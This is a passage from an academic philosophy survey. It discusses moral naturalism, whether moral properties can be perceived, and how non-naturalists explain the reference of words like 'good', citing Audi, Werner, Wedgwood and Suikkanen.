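If "good" refers to a natural cluster, what counts as good depends on which goods happen to belong together. Boyd admits that his view rests on optimistic claims about human potential. If friendship, autonomy and the other goods turned out to regularly undermine each other, there would be no single property for "good" to refer to. He also accepts that some moral questions have no answer, just as there is no answer to exactly when one species became two. His list includes only human needs. On a strict reading, a burned cat's suffering therefore matters only through its effect on people, whereas the obvious explanation of why burning a cat is bad is that the cat suffers. Boyd offers the account as an example of how naturalism might go, so a naturalist could add the needs of animals. But she would have to show that those needs are also part of the cluster that regulates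 the word "good", and it is easy to imagine a community in which they are not.

A naturalist also has to accept that other communities could use "good" for something else without making a mistake. Sharon Street thinks this is a problem for realism, because no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose sense of the word was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends the realist answer Timothy Williamson gives in the book it discusses. On this answer, two groups talking about different properties may each be stating mind-independent truths. Minds affect only which property a group picks out with a word, as with every word.

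That answer is correct about truth, but it does not help a person who wants to know which of the two properties to live by. If she asks whether she ought to promote our "good" or theirs, her word "ought" already refers to something that regulates its use in her community. Moore thought there was a further question here with its own answer. Boyd says that the unity of the cluster can make concern for goodness a guide to action for morally concerned people. Someone who knows all about the cluster but does not care about it has made no mistake about what is good, and on Boyd's view she need not have overlooked any further fact about value.

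## Moral perception: reaching value through the natural facts that ground it

A non-naturalist can give causes a part in evaluative thought without claiming that value has effects. The properties that make an act wrong do have effects, and some philosophers think that people perceive wrongness by perceiving those properties. In Harman's example of children setting a cat on fire, light from the flames and the sound of the cat's cries reach you in the ordinary way. On this view, you can see that the children are doing wrong in the same sense of "see" in which you see that the cat is on fire.

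### Seeing a wrong and seeing its wrongness

In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) distinguishes seeing a wrongful deed, as a dog can when it watches a stabbing, from moral perception, in which a person perceives the wrongness as well as the deed. Suppose a man receives change for a hundred-dollar bill and then tells an acquaintance who needs a small loan that he has no more cash. Anyone who saw the change and heard the remark has heard a lie. Audi thinks a listener with some moral understanding can also hear that the man is wronging his acquaintance.

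He explains how by comparing perception with action. You greet a friend by raising your hand, but you do not raise your hand by doing anything else. Similarly, you see a tree by seeing the colour and shape of its leaves, but you do not see these by seeing anything else. Colour and shape are therefore basic for human sight. Wrongness is not, but we can still see it by seeing the properties it depends on. You might see a man wrong his neighbour by seeing him slash the tyres of the neighbour's car. You would need to know whose car it is and have some grasp of why destroying other people's property matters, but you would not need to infer that the act is wrong.

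Audi can treat moral perception as causal without giving wrongness any effects. When you recognize your friend Rosaria in an airport, her colour and shape are the main causes of your recognition, and the property of being Rosaria is not a cause. Similarly, when you see an injustice, its base properties are the main causes of your perception. Audi takes no position on whether moral properties have effects of their own, so a non-naturalist who thinks they have none can accept his account as it stands.

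It is harder to say how such a perception represents wrongness. A visual experience of a tree works a little like a map, with parts that correspond to parts of the tree. No experience maps injustice in this way, and Audi thinks it is a mistake to expect one to. He looks instead to a felt response. If an aid worker hands a small family a larger box of food than the bigger families in the queue, you may sense that something is unjust. The feeling may be disapproval or revulsion, or just an impression that the deed does not fit the circumstances. It has to be integrated with your perception of the unequal boxes, so that you are disposed to think the distribution wrong *because* one family received more. A child may feel this before she has the concept of injustice. The response can also be mistaken, as when someone sees intimidation in a heated exchange that two friends planned in advance.

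Jonathan Dancy objects that adding outrage to a perception of base properties does not seem to produce a state with moral content. Audi replies that in one sense the experience represents wrongdoing simply by representing the properties that ground it, because their presence entails that someone is doing wrong. But a dog that watches a stabbing may also represent properties whose presence entails wrongdoing, and Audi does not think the dog perceives the wrongness. So the felt response has to make the difference. When you see an unequal distribution of food, the integration of your felt response with what you see explains why the response concerns that distribution, but not why it is about the injustice of the distribution rather than just its inequality.

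The airport example is less helpful here. Rosaria's colour and shape make you think of Rosaria, rather than a twin who looks just like her, because you have met Rosaria before. If you had met only the twin, they would have made you think of the twin. So even if the property of being Rosaria does not cause your recognition, Rosaria did cause the memories that make it a recognition of *her*. But if wrongness is inert, it could not have caused such memories.

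Audi also compares seeing injustice with seeing anger. We see that a man is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him shout. Audi admits that these signs are effects of anger, whereas the properties through which we see a wrong are its grounds. But he asks why perception should be limited to effects, since we can also know of a thing through causes that guarantee it. This is a fair point about knowledge, since a person who sees a vase falling towards a stone floor can know that it is about to break. But the fact that the fall guarantees the breaking does not settle whether her experience is already *about* the breaking or only about a falling vase.

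### McBrayer and McGrath on the causal objection

Critics of moral perception argue that nobody perceives moral properties, because perceiving something requires causal contact with it and nobody has causal contact with moral properties. Justin McBrayer replies that this objection fails whichever of three views of moral properties is true. By moral perception he means perceiving something *as* having a moral property. For example, a person who sees a university president for the first time may not see him as the president.

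The causal objection has little force against two views of moral properties. On the first, they are secondary natural properties, meaning powers to produce certain responses in observers. Many philosophers think colours are like this, and they don't conclude that we can't see red. On the second, moral properties are natural but don't depend on observers' responses. Boyd's cluster is an example, and if it can cause anything, it can presumably cause perceptions.

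Moral perception is harder to explain if moral properties are non-natural and inert. As Crow (2014) explains in *The Mystery of Moral Perception*, its defenders generally answer that we are in indirect contact with such properties through the natural properties that ground them. McBrayer proposes to amend the causal condition so that other relations can satisfy it, provided they ensure that the perception does not match the fact by accident. Supervenience goes some way towards ensuring this, since an act with the natural properties of the cat-burning could not have failed to be wrong. But a match also requires the perceiver to respond to those properties with an impression of wrongness rather than rightness, and supervenience does nothing to ensure that she does.

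According to Werner's *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism* (2023), Sarah McGrath holds that experience represents only non-moral properties but can still give us moral knowledge without inference. She compares moral knowledge with our knowledge of trees on a Humean view, where we visually experience only flat patches of colour. On that view we still know that there is a tree in the room, and we obviously don't know it by pure reflection, so perception must be able to give us knowledge of things that our experience does not represent. If it can do this for trees, McGrath sees no reason why it could not do it for wrongness.

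*A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (Faraci 2015) quotes one of McGrath's examples, in which Alice believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. Alice gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that nothing is wrong with their relationship. She does not reach this belief by noticing that they are faithful or considerate, because by the principles she accepts, these qualities would not make the relationship permissible. McGrath thinks Alice simply learned it from her acquaintance with them.

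On this view, no inert property appears in experience, which removes the puzzle about how one could. But Alice's new moral belief is about permissibility, so we can still ask how the belief comes to be about that property. Getting to know Bob and Chuck might equally have led her to believe that they are happy, or that they harm nobody.

### The strict and weak causal conditions

Werner defends the stronger view that moral properties appear in the content of experience itself. He begins with three claims that seem inconsistent:

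1. Non-natural moral properties have no effects.
2. We have access to them through perception.
3. Perception is essentially a causal relation.

He thinks all three claims can be true, because the third does not specify which properties of a scene must cause the perception. Suppose Norma sees that it is bad that Tibbles, a cat, is on fire. For her experience to be a perception rather than a hallucination, Tibbles must be among its causes, and he is. Her perception is therefore causal, although the badness she perceives causes nothing.

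This is not enough by itself, because causal contact with a thing does not put a person in contact with all its properties. Someone who sees a closed box across a room does not thereby see how heavy it is. Werner asks what the causal requirement on each perceived property should be. The most natural answer is a strict causal condition. Necessarily, if an experience represents a property, then that property, or the fact that something has it, at least partly causes the experience. If this is right, no experience represents a causally inert property.

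His argument against the strict condition is addressed to liberals about perception, who think that experience represents more than shapes, colours and sounds. Conservatives deny this, so they will reject moral perception whatever the causal condition is. Many liberals accept that we perceive at least one of three kinds of property that cause trouble for the strict condition.

Some philosophers think that we perceive absences, such as a gap in a row of coins, the holes in a Swiss cheese, or silence. If silence is only the lack of sound, it is unclear whether it can cause anything. Werner admits that this is contentious. We do say that a sudden silence woke the baby, and a critic might take such remarks literally.

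Others think that we perceive affordances. The psychologist James Gibson, who introduced the idea, described them as what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A cup can look as though you could pick it up, and the liquid in it can look drinkable. The cup's shape and size make it possible to pick up and affect your eyes, but the possibility arguably has no effects of its own.

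The last kind of case is the perception of other people's mental states. Rowland Stout argues that we can "literally perceive someone's anger", without inferring it from the person's face. Philosophers disagree about whether mental states have effects, but Werner knows of nobody who argues that we can't see anger because it might have no effects. The debate about whether we perceive mental states is instead about what such experiences are like and whether the brain has special systems for reading minds.

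Anger is perhaps the weakest of these examples. Most people who think we see anger also think it makes people shout, and if they came to believe it never did, they might well stop thinking we see it. Affordances are the best comparison. Whether you can pick up a cup, like whether an act is wrong, depends on properties that affect you, and it is hard to say what further effect the possibility of picking it up would have.

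Werner concludes that liberals should accept a condition at least as weak as this: necessarily, if a property F is part of the content of a person's experience, then at least part of the cause of the experience is either F itself or some property, or set of properties, that perceptually grounds F. The perceptual grounds of a property are the simpler properties on the basis of which we perceive it, as we perceive a table on the basis of edges and shades of brown. Causally inert badness can meet this condition, because the flames and the cat's movements cause Norma's experience and she perceives the badness on the basis of them. Werner adds that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for perceiving a property, and that it may still be too strong, depending on what we say about absences and the other cases.

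The perceptual grounds of badness are not always the properties that make the thing bad. The burning is bad because the cat is in pain, but Norma sees flames and frantic movements, which are signs of pain that a film crew could fake. Two links therefore connect what she sees to the badness: the cat's pain causes its movements, and the pain makes the burning bad. If badness is inert, the second link cannot causally affect Norma.

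### Which values could a person perceive?

Even if people can perceive some moral properties, they may not be able to perceive all of them. In *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, Werner (2019) develops a test for which ones they can perceive, starting from Elijah Chudnoff's argument against moral perception. If your oven chimes when it reaches 450 degrees, you hear the chime, but you need to know how the oven works to know that it is hot. Similarly, you can see that a car is next to a fire hydrant, but not that it is parked illegally, because the law is not in view. Chudnoff thinks moral judgements always depend in this way on something out of view. On his view, Joan may see that a woman who is standing is uncomfortable, but Joan doesn't see that she herself has a duty to help, or that nothing outweighs that duty.

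Werner needs a test that explains why you are visually aware of a cat on a mat in front of you but not of a cat 100 miles away, even if a light in your room comes on whenever the distant cat lies on its mat. It would be too demanding to require that no experience without a cat could feel the same. By that standard, you would never be aware of a cat, because seeing a perfect model of one could feel the same.

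His solution is the Counterfactual Strengthening Test. It uses the notion of a perceptual field, which contains the objects and properties that affect a person's senses through a normal causal chain and contribute to what her experience is like. A person is perceptually aware of a thing's having a property N only if there is no set of facts such that:

- the facts lie outside her perceptual field;
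- if they had not obtained, the thing might not have had N;
- if they had been different, her experience would have felt exactly the same.

If you look at a street in Chicago, you can be aware of something green in front of you, because no change elsewhere in the world would remove the green without changing your experience. But you are not perceptually aware that the street is in Chicago, because it could have looked the same if Chicago had never existed. The possibility of a model cat no longer matters, because the test covers only what would have happened if the facts outside your visual field had been different, not everything that could conceivably have happened.

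In Werner's version of the burning cat case, Nikki sees children set a cat on fire. Somebody might have reliably told the children that thousands of people would die unless they did this. The act would then not have been wrong, but Nikki would have seen exactly what she sees now. So she can't be perceptually aware that it is wrong. The cat's pain, however, would still have been bad, and no fact outside her visual field could remove the pain without changing what she sees. If Nikki can be aware of the pain, this test does not rule out her being aware of its badness.

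Werner distinguishes pro tanto properties, which other considerations can outweigh, from all-things-considered properties, which settle the matter. He also separates narrowly evaluative properties, such as goodness and badness, from deontic properties, which concern what agents have reason to do. His results are roughly as follows.

| | Good and bad | Reasons, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pro tanto | A person can be aware of them when their grounds are in view | Sometimes, for another person's reasons; possibly, for one's own |
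| All things considered | No, if there are any such properties | No |

Whether you can be aware of someone's reason to act depends on the details of the case. Suppose you see a child drowning and a woman reading a magazine beside the pool. She may have no reason to jump in if she can't swim. If her job is to watch the child, you can be aware of her reason, because if she couldn't swim, she probably wouldn't have the job and you would be seeing someone else. But if she just happens to be there, you can't be aware of her reason, because she would look the same whether or not she could swim. You can't be aware of all badness this way either. If income inequality is bad, its grounds are spread over a whole country, which nobody can see at once.

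These results rest on some moral assumptions. An absolutist who thinks that killing is always wrong could say that Nikki would be aware of the wrongness of a killing. But if Werner is right about most cases, then Harman's remark that you can see that the burning is *wrong* is false. You can see at most that something bad is going on. Someone whose only source of moral knowledge is perception would have to work out general principles from many such perceptions, or do without them.

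Passing the test is only necessary for being aware of a property, and Werner refers to McBrayer and others for an answer to the causal objection. Whether a property passes also depends only on where its grounds are. The badness of the cat's pain passes because the pain is in view, so anything else the pain guarantees passes too. The test therefore excludes values whose grounds are elsewhere, but it does not help us decide whether Nikki's experience represents the badness, the pain, or the disjunctive natural property necessarily coextensive with badness.

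### The rules that lead from pain to badness

Crow allows that indirect contact with wrongness may satisfy the causal condition on perception, but argues that it still fails to explain why moral perception is reliable. When you hold a tomato, its round surface presses on your hand, and your perceptual system produces something like a copy of what touched it. If you see that hoodlums torturing a cat are doing wrong, your perceptual system has to add something that never touched your senses. To do this reliably, it must follow a bridge principle, a rule that leads from natural properties to moral ones.

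A person whose perceptual system followed the rule that torturing babies is right would have the same causal contact with an act of torture as anybody else, but she would see it as right. The success of moral perception therefore depends on the perceptual system following true rules, and causal contact with the act does not explain why anyone's system follows them.

A defender of moral perception can point out that ordinary perception needs such rules too. You see a whole tomato although only its front reflects light into your eyes, so your perceptual system must be following some rule about the backs of tomatoes. Crow accepts this but answers that defenders still owe an explanation of why we follow true moral rules. We could explain the tomato rule by the fact that people turn tomatoes round and pick them up, so that the back affects their senses directly. This kind of explanation isn't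 available for moral rules, because an act's wrongness never affects the senses directly.

Evolution may have favoured people who followed roughly the right moral rules, but as Crow says, this explanation gives moral perception no advantage, because someone who thinks that we know moral principles by pure reflection can use it too. He also suspects that the felt sense of injustice is an intuition of the kind that reflection produces. Suppose you see Jones read the time from a broken clock that happens to be right. You can just "see" that Jones doesn't know the time. You do see Jones and the clock, but many philosophers would say that your conviction that Jones lacks knowledge doesn't come from sight.

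Faraci similarly argues that the perceiver needs background knowledge. In his example, Norm and Vera are driving when a bus cuts them off, and Norm sees from Vera's scowl that she is angry. Because he can't read her mind, he can know this only if he already knows that a scowl like that indicates anger. To show that moral perception is likewise based on non-moral experience, Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, imagines a convincing fake of the cat-burning, with a mechanical cat and holographic fire. Anyone who sees wrongness in the real thing would see it in the fake, although nobody is doing anything wrong. So the impression of wrongness depends on how the scene looks, and the perceiver needs to know that acts that look like this are wrong.

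She could not have learned all such principles by perception. You can learn by smell that it is about to rain because you have noticed that a certain smell precedes rain, which you can also perceive in other ways. To learn this way that burning a cat is wrong, you would have to notice that wrongness accompanies cat-burnings, so you would already need some other way of perceiving wrongness. That other way would depend on a further principle, such as that causing suffering is wrong, and the same question would arise about how you learned it.

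Werner replies, as Faraci reports, that people often perceive one thing on the basis of another without knowing how the two are related. He can tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but has no beliefs about which features of their sounds distinguish them. His auditory system makes the transition for him. The system that produces moral perceptions might do the same without knowledge of any principle.

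Faraci accepts that this is possible but asks why such a system would be reliable. It is fairly easy to explain why people recognize chairs reliably. They try out the concept on things that look like chairs and are corrected, and something is a chair if it fits the concept they learn. By contrast, nobody can tell that the liquid in a glass is H2O just by applying the concepts of hydrogen, oxygen and the number two, so someone first had to discover that water is H2O. Unless moral words have definitions in natural terms, recognizing wrongness is like recognizing H2O. But chemists could examine water in other ways, whereas the non-naturalist has no independent way of detecting wrongness to compare with the sight of burning cats.

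### Perception or trained judgement

Some philosophers doubt that moral properties appear in perceptual experience, even if people have unreflective impressions of right and wrong. In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2017) is willing to suppose that experience can represent properties such as being a pine tree and that a person's beliefs can influence how things look to her, but he thinks moral impressions have a simpler explanation.

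One argument for moral perception compares two people who watch the cat burn and believe that what they see is bad. Norma is horrified and does not have to think about it. Alex, who has an emotional disorder, feels no sympathy or revulsion and has to work it out. If they see the same shapes, colours and movements, perhaps their experiences differ because badness appears in hers and not in his. Väyrynen replies with the case of Marie, a physicist who looks at a trail in a cloud chamber and can "see" that a proton is passing, which an untrained person would have to work out. It would be surprising if protons appeared in Marie's visual experience, and it is easier to suppose that training has made her judgement immediate. The same may be true of Norma, though her judgement is also closely tied to her feelings.

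He adds that the same moral impression can come from very different sources. A photograph of a child living on the street can strike us as showing something bad, and so can a crime that we imagine or that somebody describes to us. A single ability to make moral judgements would explain all these cases. If the impression is perceptual when the scene is in front of us, we need another explanation for the other cases. Moral perception would also require the perceptual system to add to what the eyes receive in two stages, first representing the cat's distress and then, on that basis, the badness of that distress.

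Moral impressions can persist when we disagree with them, which counts in favour of moral perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a utilitarian who has convinced herself that the children are justified may still be unable to help seeing the burning as wrong. But habits of judgement and feeling are also hard to change, and people check moral impressions the way they check judgements. Väyrynen observes that people who doubt a moral impression usually consider whether they have overlooked a relevant feature, or try to imagine the situation from a different perspective, rather than looking more closely or measuring anything.

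His case rests on simplicity, so independent evidence that badness appears in perceptual experience would weaken it. He also points out that Audi claims only that we perceive moral properties by perceiving their grounds, not that they figure in the content of perceptual experience. He does not deny that Norma represents the burning as bad. He and his opponents disagree about whether this representation belongs to her perception or to a judgement that the perception prompts. So both sides need an account of what makes her perception or judgement a representation of badness.

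### Why the state is about badness

Suppose a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain so that it looks to the patient as if there is a clock on the shelf. By chance, a clock just like the one she seems to see is there. Her experience is accurate, but she doesn't see the clock, because it plays no part in causing her experience. Cases like this lead people to accept a causal condition on perceiving. The condition explains why she doesn't see the clock, but not why her experience is about a clock, since it is about one even though no clock is causing it.

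Werner's weak condition is also a condition on perceiving. It applies to a property that is already part of the content of an experience, and it requires that the property or its perceptual grounds help cause the experience. A theory of content would have to explain how the property came to be part of the content. The notion of a perceptual ground does not explain this, because the flames and the cat's movements are perceptual grounds of badness only for someone who perceives badness on the basis of them.

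Suppose Nikki sees the burning of the cat as bad, while a sadist beside her sees it as good. A vet with them is too busy assessing the cat's injuries to see the burning as either. The same flames and movements cause all three experiences. Nikki's experience meets the weak condition for badness. If that condition requires only that the simpler properties on which an impression is based help to cause the impression, the sadist's experience meets the condition for goodness. Causal contact with the cat therefore doesn't explain why Nikki's experience is about badness and the sadist's is not.

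One could turn the weak condition into a theory by saying that a state is about every property that causes it or that is grounded by the properties that cause it. But the burning is painful for the cat, upsetting for its owner and dangerous for the children, as well as bad, so Nikki's state would be about all of these properties. The informational theorist could narrow them down by saying that her state is about the property shared by everything that produces it, including thefts and humiliations as well as fires. But this doesn't distinguish badness from the disjunctive property that always accompanies it.

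Absences and affordances do not remove the difficulty, because other facts help to settle what experiences of them are about. An experience of silence stops when somebody makes a noise. If a cup looks as though you could pick it up but is too wide or too heavy, you will fail when you try. You learn from such failures, and your experiences guide you well because you can usually pick up the cups that look that way. A theory that bases content on success can therefore explain why the experience is about what you can pick up. In the case of badness, retaliation and lost trust seem to explain the successes and failures just as well as badness does. So even if affordances show that people can perceive an inert property, they don't show how an experience comes to represent value.

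Werner acknowledges in a note that the non-naturalist still needs a theory of how perceptual content is fixed that does not require a causal connection to the property represented. He cites several proposals, including an earlier one of his own that appeals to justification. His defence of moral knowledge also relies on such a theory. Critics argue that our moral beliefs are not knowledge unless moral facts help to explain why we hold them. He replies that if badness helps to explain why certain experiences represent badness, then it also helps to explain why beliefs based on those experiences are reliable. But a theory of content might give badness no such role, for example by appealing only to how people use the concept, and then his reply would not work.

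McGrath avoids these questions about experience, but they arise again about Alice's belief. What Alice saw of Bob and Chuck caused the belief, but she might have formed quite different beliefs from the same evidence. Werner uses the case of ghost hunters to make a point about reliability, but it also shows that a belief can be about something very different from its cause. The hunters' meters detect electromagnetic fields, and the readings cause them to believe that a ghost is present. Their belief is about ghosts because the thought of a ghost, like that of a unicorn, combines simpler thoughts. If good is simple, as Moore held, the thought of good cannot be explained this way. But Alice's belief also has different effects from a belief that her neighbours are happy. She stops condemning their relationship, objects when others condemn it, and no longer thinks that they ought to separate.

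## Accounts that fix evaluative content without causes

Perhaps the effects of Alice's new belief, such as no longer condemning her neighbours, make it a belief about permissibility, whatever caused it. A non-naturalist who accepts this rejects Connection, the requirement of a causal or informational link between a state and what it is about, and can keep both inert value and evaluative content. But she still has to answer Enoch's question of why "good" refers to goodness and not to some other property or to none. She needs a replacement for Connection, and it has to distinguish goodness from the enormous disjunctive natural property that all and only good things always have.

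### From judgement to intention

In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), Wedgwood argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning, the kind of thinking that ends in an intention, is enough to settle which property, if any, the term stands for. He models the account on words like "or". A person who understands "or" is ready to infer "It is raining or snowing" from "It is raining", or from "It is snowing", and finds both inferences too obvious to need justifying. Wedgwood gives the word whatever meaning makes best sense of these rules of inference, judged by two tests. Validity requires that the rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and completeness requires that the conclusion be true only in cases the rules cover. Suppose "It is raining or snowing" meant that it is raining, or snowing, or Tuesday. Both rules would still be valid, but the sentence would also be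 true on a dry Tuesday, which neither rule covers, so this meaning fails the test of completeness.

The rule for "better" leads to an intention instead of a belief. On Sinclair's (2017) account of the rule in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, accepting that one act is a better thing for you to do than another commits you to intending to do it rather than the other, if you do either. Intentions and preferences are neither true nor false, so Wedgwood restates his tests in terms of correctness. A preference is correct if it conforms to the goals of practical reasoning, whatever those are. The tests then require "better" to refer to a relation that one act bears to another exactly when it is correct to prefer the first to the second. Wedgwood thinks this is the relation of being better.

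The account does not require betterness to cause anything. It also handles Moral Twin Earth, because people on both planets use "good" to guide what they do, so they share a concept and really disagree. It explains why Moore could not find a definition of "good" in natural terms, since a person can master a rule that leads from a judgement to an intention without learning any list of features that good things have.

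Wedgwood does not seem to regard value as inert. *The nature of normativity* (Wedgwood 2007) has chapters called "Irreducibility and causal efficacy" and "Non-reductive naturalism". Enoch does regard value as inert, and he adopts Wedgwood's theory with small changes, so the theory can help him only if it works for a property with no effects.

### Anya and the rabbits

Werner tests the theory with Anya, who has a concept he labels O\*. If she is rational, she intends to do whatever she judges that she O\* to do, so she follows the rule for "ought" perfectly. But she bases these judgements on how much pain acts would cause rabbits, and she treats it as a platitude that she O\* to do whatever would cause them the most pain. Werner thinks that O\* cannot be about what Anya ought to do, unless the rest of us are gravely mistaken about our obligations. He concludes that the theory also needs an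 input condition, which says when to make the judgement, and that competent users must more or less share it.

A defender of Wedgwood could accept the result that Werner finds absurd and say that Anya is thinking about what she ought to do, but has appalling views about it. Horgan and Timmons want to say much the same of the people on Moral Twin Earth. How plausible this reply is depends on what else we add to the story. If Anya feels guilty when she spares a rabbit and argues with people who disapprove of her, it is natural to think that she has our concept. If she instead regards the link to rabbits as part of what O\* *means*, she will think we have misunderstood the word when we deny the link, and then it is hard to see what we disagree about. Wedgwood's rule is the same in both versions, so it doesn't distinguish them.

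Some critics think that the rule gives the concept no referent. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, argue that someone could master the rule without giving any sign that she takes her judgements to answer to a real evaluative property. If mastery requires her to take them that way, the account presupposes the understanding of value that it should explain. Sinclair generalizes the point, finding it implausible that a concept refers to a property in the world if people can be fully competent with the concept without being sensitive to any such property.

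Wedgwood answers that independent arguments show that moral concepts refer to real properties, so the rule only has to settle which ones. Sinclair replies that the referent then depends on something other than what it takes to have the concept. Two concepts could follow the same rule, with one referring to a real property and the other to nothing, even though people who had the first could do nothing more than people who had the second. He adds that "or" and "not", on which Wedgwood models his account, do not seem to stand for anything in the world. He concludes that an account based on practical role really supports expressivism. In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Camil Golub argues that naturalists who are not expressivists cannot fully explain radical moral disagreement either. He treats the question of what a moral word refers to as itself a moral question.

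The missing input condition might lie in what Anya would think after ideal reflection. A person who mistakes XYZ for water still means H2O by "water" if she would correct herself once she knew the chemistry. The Schroeters have since developed a view of this sort, on which the thinker reflects on her whole community's history of using a word, not just her own. Werner asks what information the reflecting thinker has. If she has only the natural facts, then on the non-naturalist's own view she could be perfectly rational and still be ignorant or mistaken about value, so nothing guarantees that she will settle on one non-natural property. If she also has the evaluative facts, stating them requires a concept such as that of a reason, and we don't yet know how that concept gets its reference. Werner knows of no solution to this problem, but he does not claim that it is insoluble.

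Even if Wedgwood's rule gives "better" a referent, it does not distinguish betterness from its natural double. Suikkanen supposes that "better than" refers to the double and applies the two tests. If a person correctly believes that X is better than Y, then X bears the double relation to Y. That relation always accompanies betterness, so it is correct to prefer X to Y, and the rule passes the test of validity. Whenever it is correct to prefer X to Y, the double relation is present, so the belief that X is better than Y is true and the rule passes the test of completeness.

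Wedgwood might accept this. He grants that his tests leave "or" with two possible referents, a function on truth values and a function that merges sets of possible worlds. He also says that his theory would be compatible with reducing betterness to a natural relation if someone could state the goals of practical reasoning in purely natural terms. Enoch cannot accept it, since he needs "good" to refer to the non-natural property.

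On Wedgwood's theory, a creature or machine can think about what it ought to do only if it is capable of intentions and its judgements about what it ought to do lead to intentions when it is rational. Alex, who watches the cat burn without revulsion, can have the concept of "ought", because Wedgwood's rule requires intentions and not feelings. A weak-willed person has the concept too, since her weakness is only a failure of rationality. A being that never intended to do anything would lack the concept, even if it sorted acts into right and wrong without error.

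### Properties that are easier to refer to

Ties between candidate referents also arise outside ethics. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date in the distant future, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every leaf that anyone has correctly called green is also grue, so past use of "green" fits both properties. Yet nobody thinks that "green" means grue. G. H. Merrill proposed an explanation, usually credited to David Lewis, on which some properties are better suited to be referents than others. Being gold is an elite property, in Lewis's term, because all gold has the atomic number 79, whereas being fashionable is not, because a trench coat and a dinner party can both be fashionable and have little else in common. On this account, when several properties fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most elite one. Elite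 properties are therefore called reference magnets, which Dunaway and McPherson describe as properties that are comparatively easy to refer to.

Suikkanen combines magnetism with the proposal that our evaluative words refer to whatever would make our most carefully considered moral convictions true. That proposal failed by itself because too many properties would make the convictions true. He divides this problem into three challenges. The contrast challenge is to explain why "good" refers to a non-natural property and not to its natural counterpart. The correct property challenge is to explain why it refers to goodness and not to another non-natural property, such as rightness. The gruesome property challenge is to explain why it does not refer to a contrived property, such as being good in our region of space and time and cruel everywhere else.

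Moore's claim that good is simple was an obstacle to explaining the thought of good as a combination of other thoughts, but here it helps the non-naturalist. The parts of a complex property explain why its bearers resemble each other, but the resemblance between bearers of a simple property has no further explanation. Suikkanen takes such brute resemblance to be the mark of a perfectly elite property. This meets the gruesome property challenge, since the bearers of a gruesome property, such as a kindness done here and a cruelty done in a distant galaxy, need not resemble each other at all.

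He answers the contrast challenge in the same way. A just distribution of the world's resources is good, and so is Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping. Both have the disjunctive natural property, but only because the disjunction includes a full description of each. Their natural features are very different, since one affects billions of people and the other affects two. If goodness is a brute similarity between them, it is more elite than the disjunctive property, and so the word "good" refers to it.

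The comparison is closer if good things share some simpler natural property, such as maximizing pleasure. Suikkanen presumes that even this property would be less elite than fundamental physical properties like negative charge, and so less elite than a simple non-natural goodness. He admits that non-naturalists still owe an account of how to compare degrees of eliteness. Naturalists will also object that he assumes goodness is simple and non-natural. But the assumption is fair for his purpose, which is only to show that people could refer to such a property if it existed.

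A different difficulty is that "good" might refer to a fundamental physical property, if those properties are perfectly elite too. Suikkanen thinks this unlikely, because every evaluative word would need its own fundamental physical property, and there are probably too few. Another worry is that words unrelated to value would also refer to goodness. He replies that if "red" referred to a non-natural property, we could not tell whether something was red by looking at it.

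Magnetism is controversial, and Putnam thought it was an ad hoc device. Suikkanen mentions the defence that we use theories of reference to explain how people use words, and that an explanation is simpler if it relies on a few fundamental properties. This defence suits "gold" better than "good", because the structure of gold helps explain what people call gold, while goodness, if it is inert, explains nothing about what people call good. The non-naturalist may do better to follow Lewis, who wrote that the constraint concerns the referents themselves and not speakers' "causal connections to the world". She then has to accept as a basic fact that some properties are easier to refer to than others.

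Werner's main reservation is that magnetism is a way of selecting among candidates that some other theory supplies, not a theory of reference. If that other theory is causal, all the candidates are natural properties, and goodness can't be the referent however elite it is. Suikkanen avoids this objection because his candidates are the properties that would make our convictions true, and goodness would do that as well as its double. But naturalists who combine magnetism with a causal theory can still exclude goodness from their candidates.

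### Good and bad as mirror images

Suikkanen considers the correct property challenge the hardest, because if goodness is simple and perfectly elite, rightness and badness presumably are too. Our convictions, such as that a just distribution of resources is good, seem to rule out badness as the referent of "good". But Putnam's argument applies here too, because we could also change what "a just distribution of resources" refers to and keep that conviction true.

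To prevent this, Suikkanen borrows from Jackson and Pettit the idea that part of the meaning of an evaluative word is its place in a network of platitudes. Jackson's examples include "The best option is the right option", "Rights impose duties" and the claim that courageous people are more likely than cowards to do what is right. Together, such platitudes specify the role a property must play to be the referent of each word. Similarly, someone who knows a railway network can restore the names erased from its map if every station has its own pattern of connections, but if the map is symmetrical, she can't tell one end from the other. Suikkanen therefore says that his answer succeeds only if the network of platitudes is asymmetrical, so that no two evaluative properties have the same pattern of relations.

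Werner doubts that we can count on this. Suppose that all evaluative concepts reduce to good and bad. It would then be hard to say what makes "good" refer to goodness and not to badness. To see how a symmetrical network might look, take these four principles:

1. Preserving something good is good.
2. Destroying something good is bad.
3. Preserving something bad is bad.
4. Destroying something bad is good.

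Exchanging "good" and "bad" throughout swaps the first principle with the third and the second with the fourth, so the list as a whole stays the same. An interpreter therefore could not use the list to determine which word stands for which property, and reference magnetism cannot determine this either if the two properties are equally elite.

Lewis met a similar problem about positive and negative charge. He said that even if the two played exactly matching roles in the laws of physics, negative charge would still be the one in the outer parts of the atoms around us. The obvious counterpart in ethics is that pain is bad and pleasure is good. Suikkanen cannot simply appeal to this, because his proposal also leaves the words "pain" and "pleasure" open to reinterpretation. But it is not clear why it should. Since pain has effects, a non-naturalist can let causes and magnets together settle what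 "pain" refers to. Once that is settled, "Pain is bad" is false if "bad" refers to goodness.

This repair makes reference depend on a community having largely correct convictions. It would imply that people who prized pain and despised pleasure were not wrong about what is good, because their word "good" would refer to something else. Anya's O\* would probably refer to hurting rabbits. A non-naturalist who wants to say that people who prize pain are mistaken could instead break the symmetry with Wedgwood's rule, since people aim at what they judge to be good and try to avoid what they judge to be bad. Suikkanen already accepts that a link between judgement and motivation makes a word normative, so he could easily add this rule.

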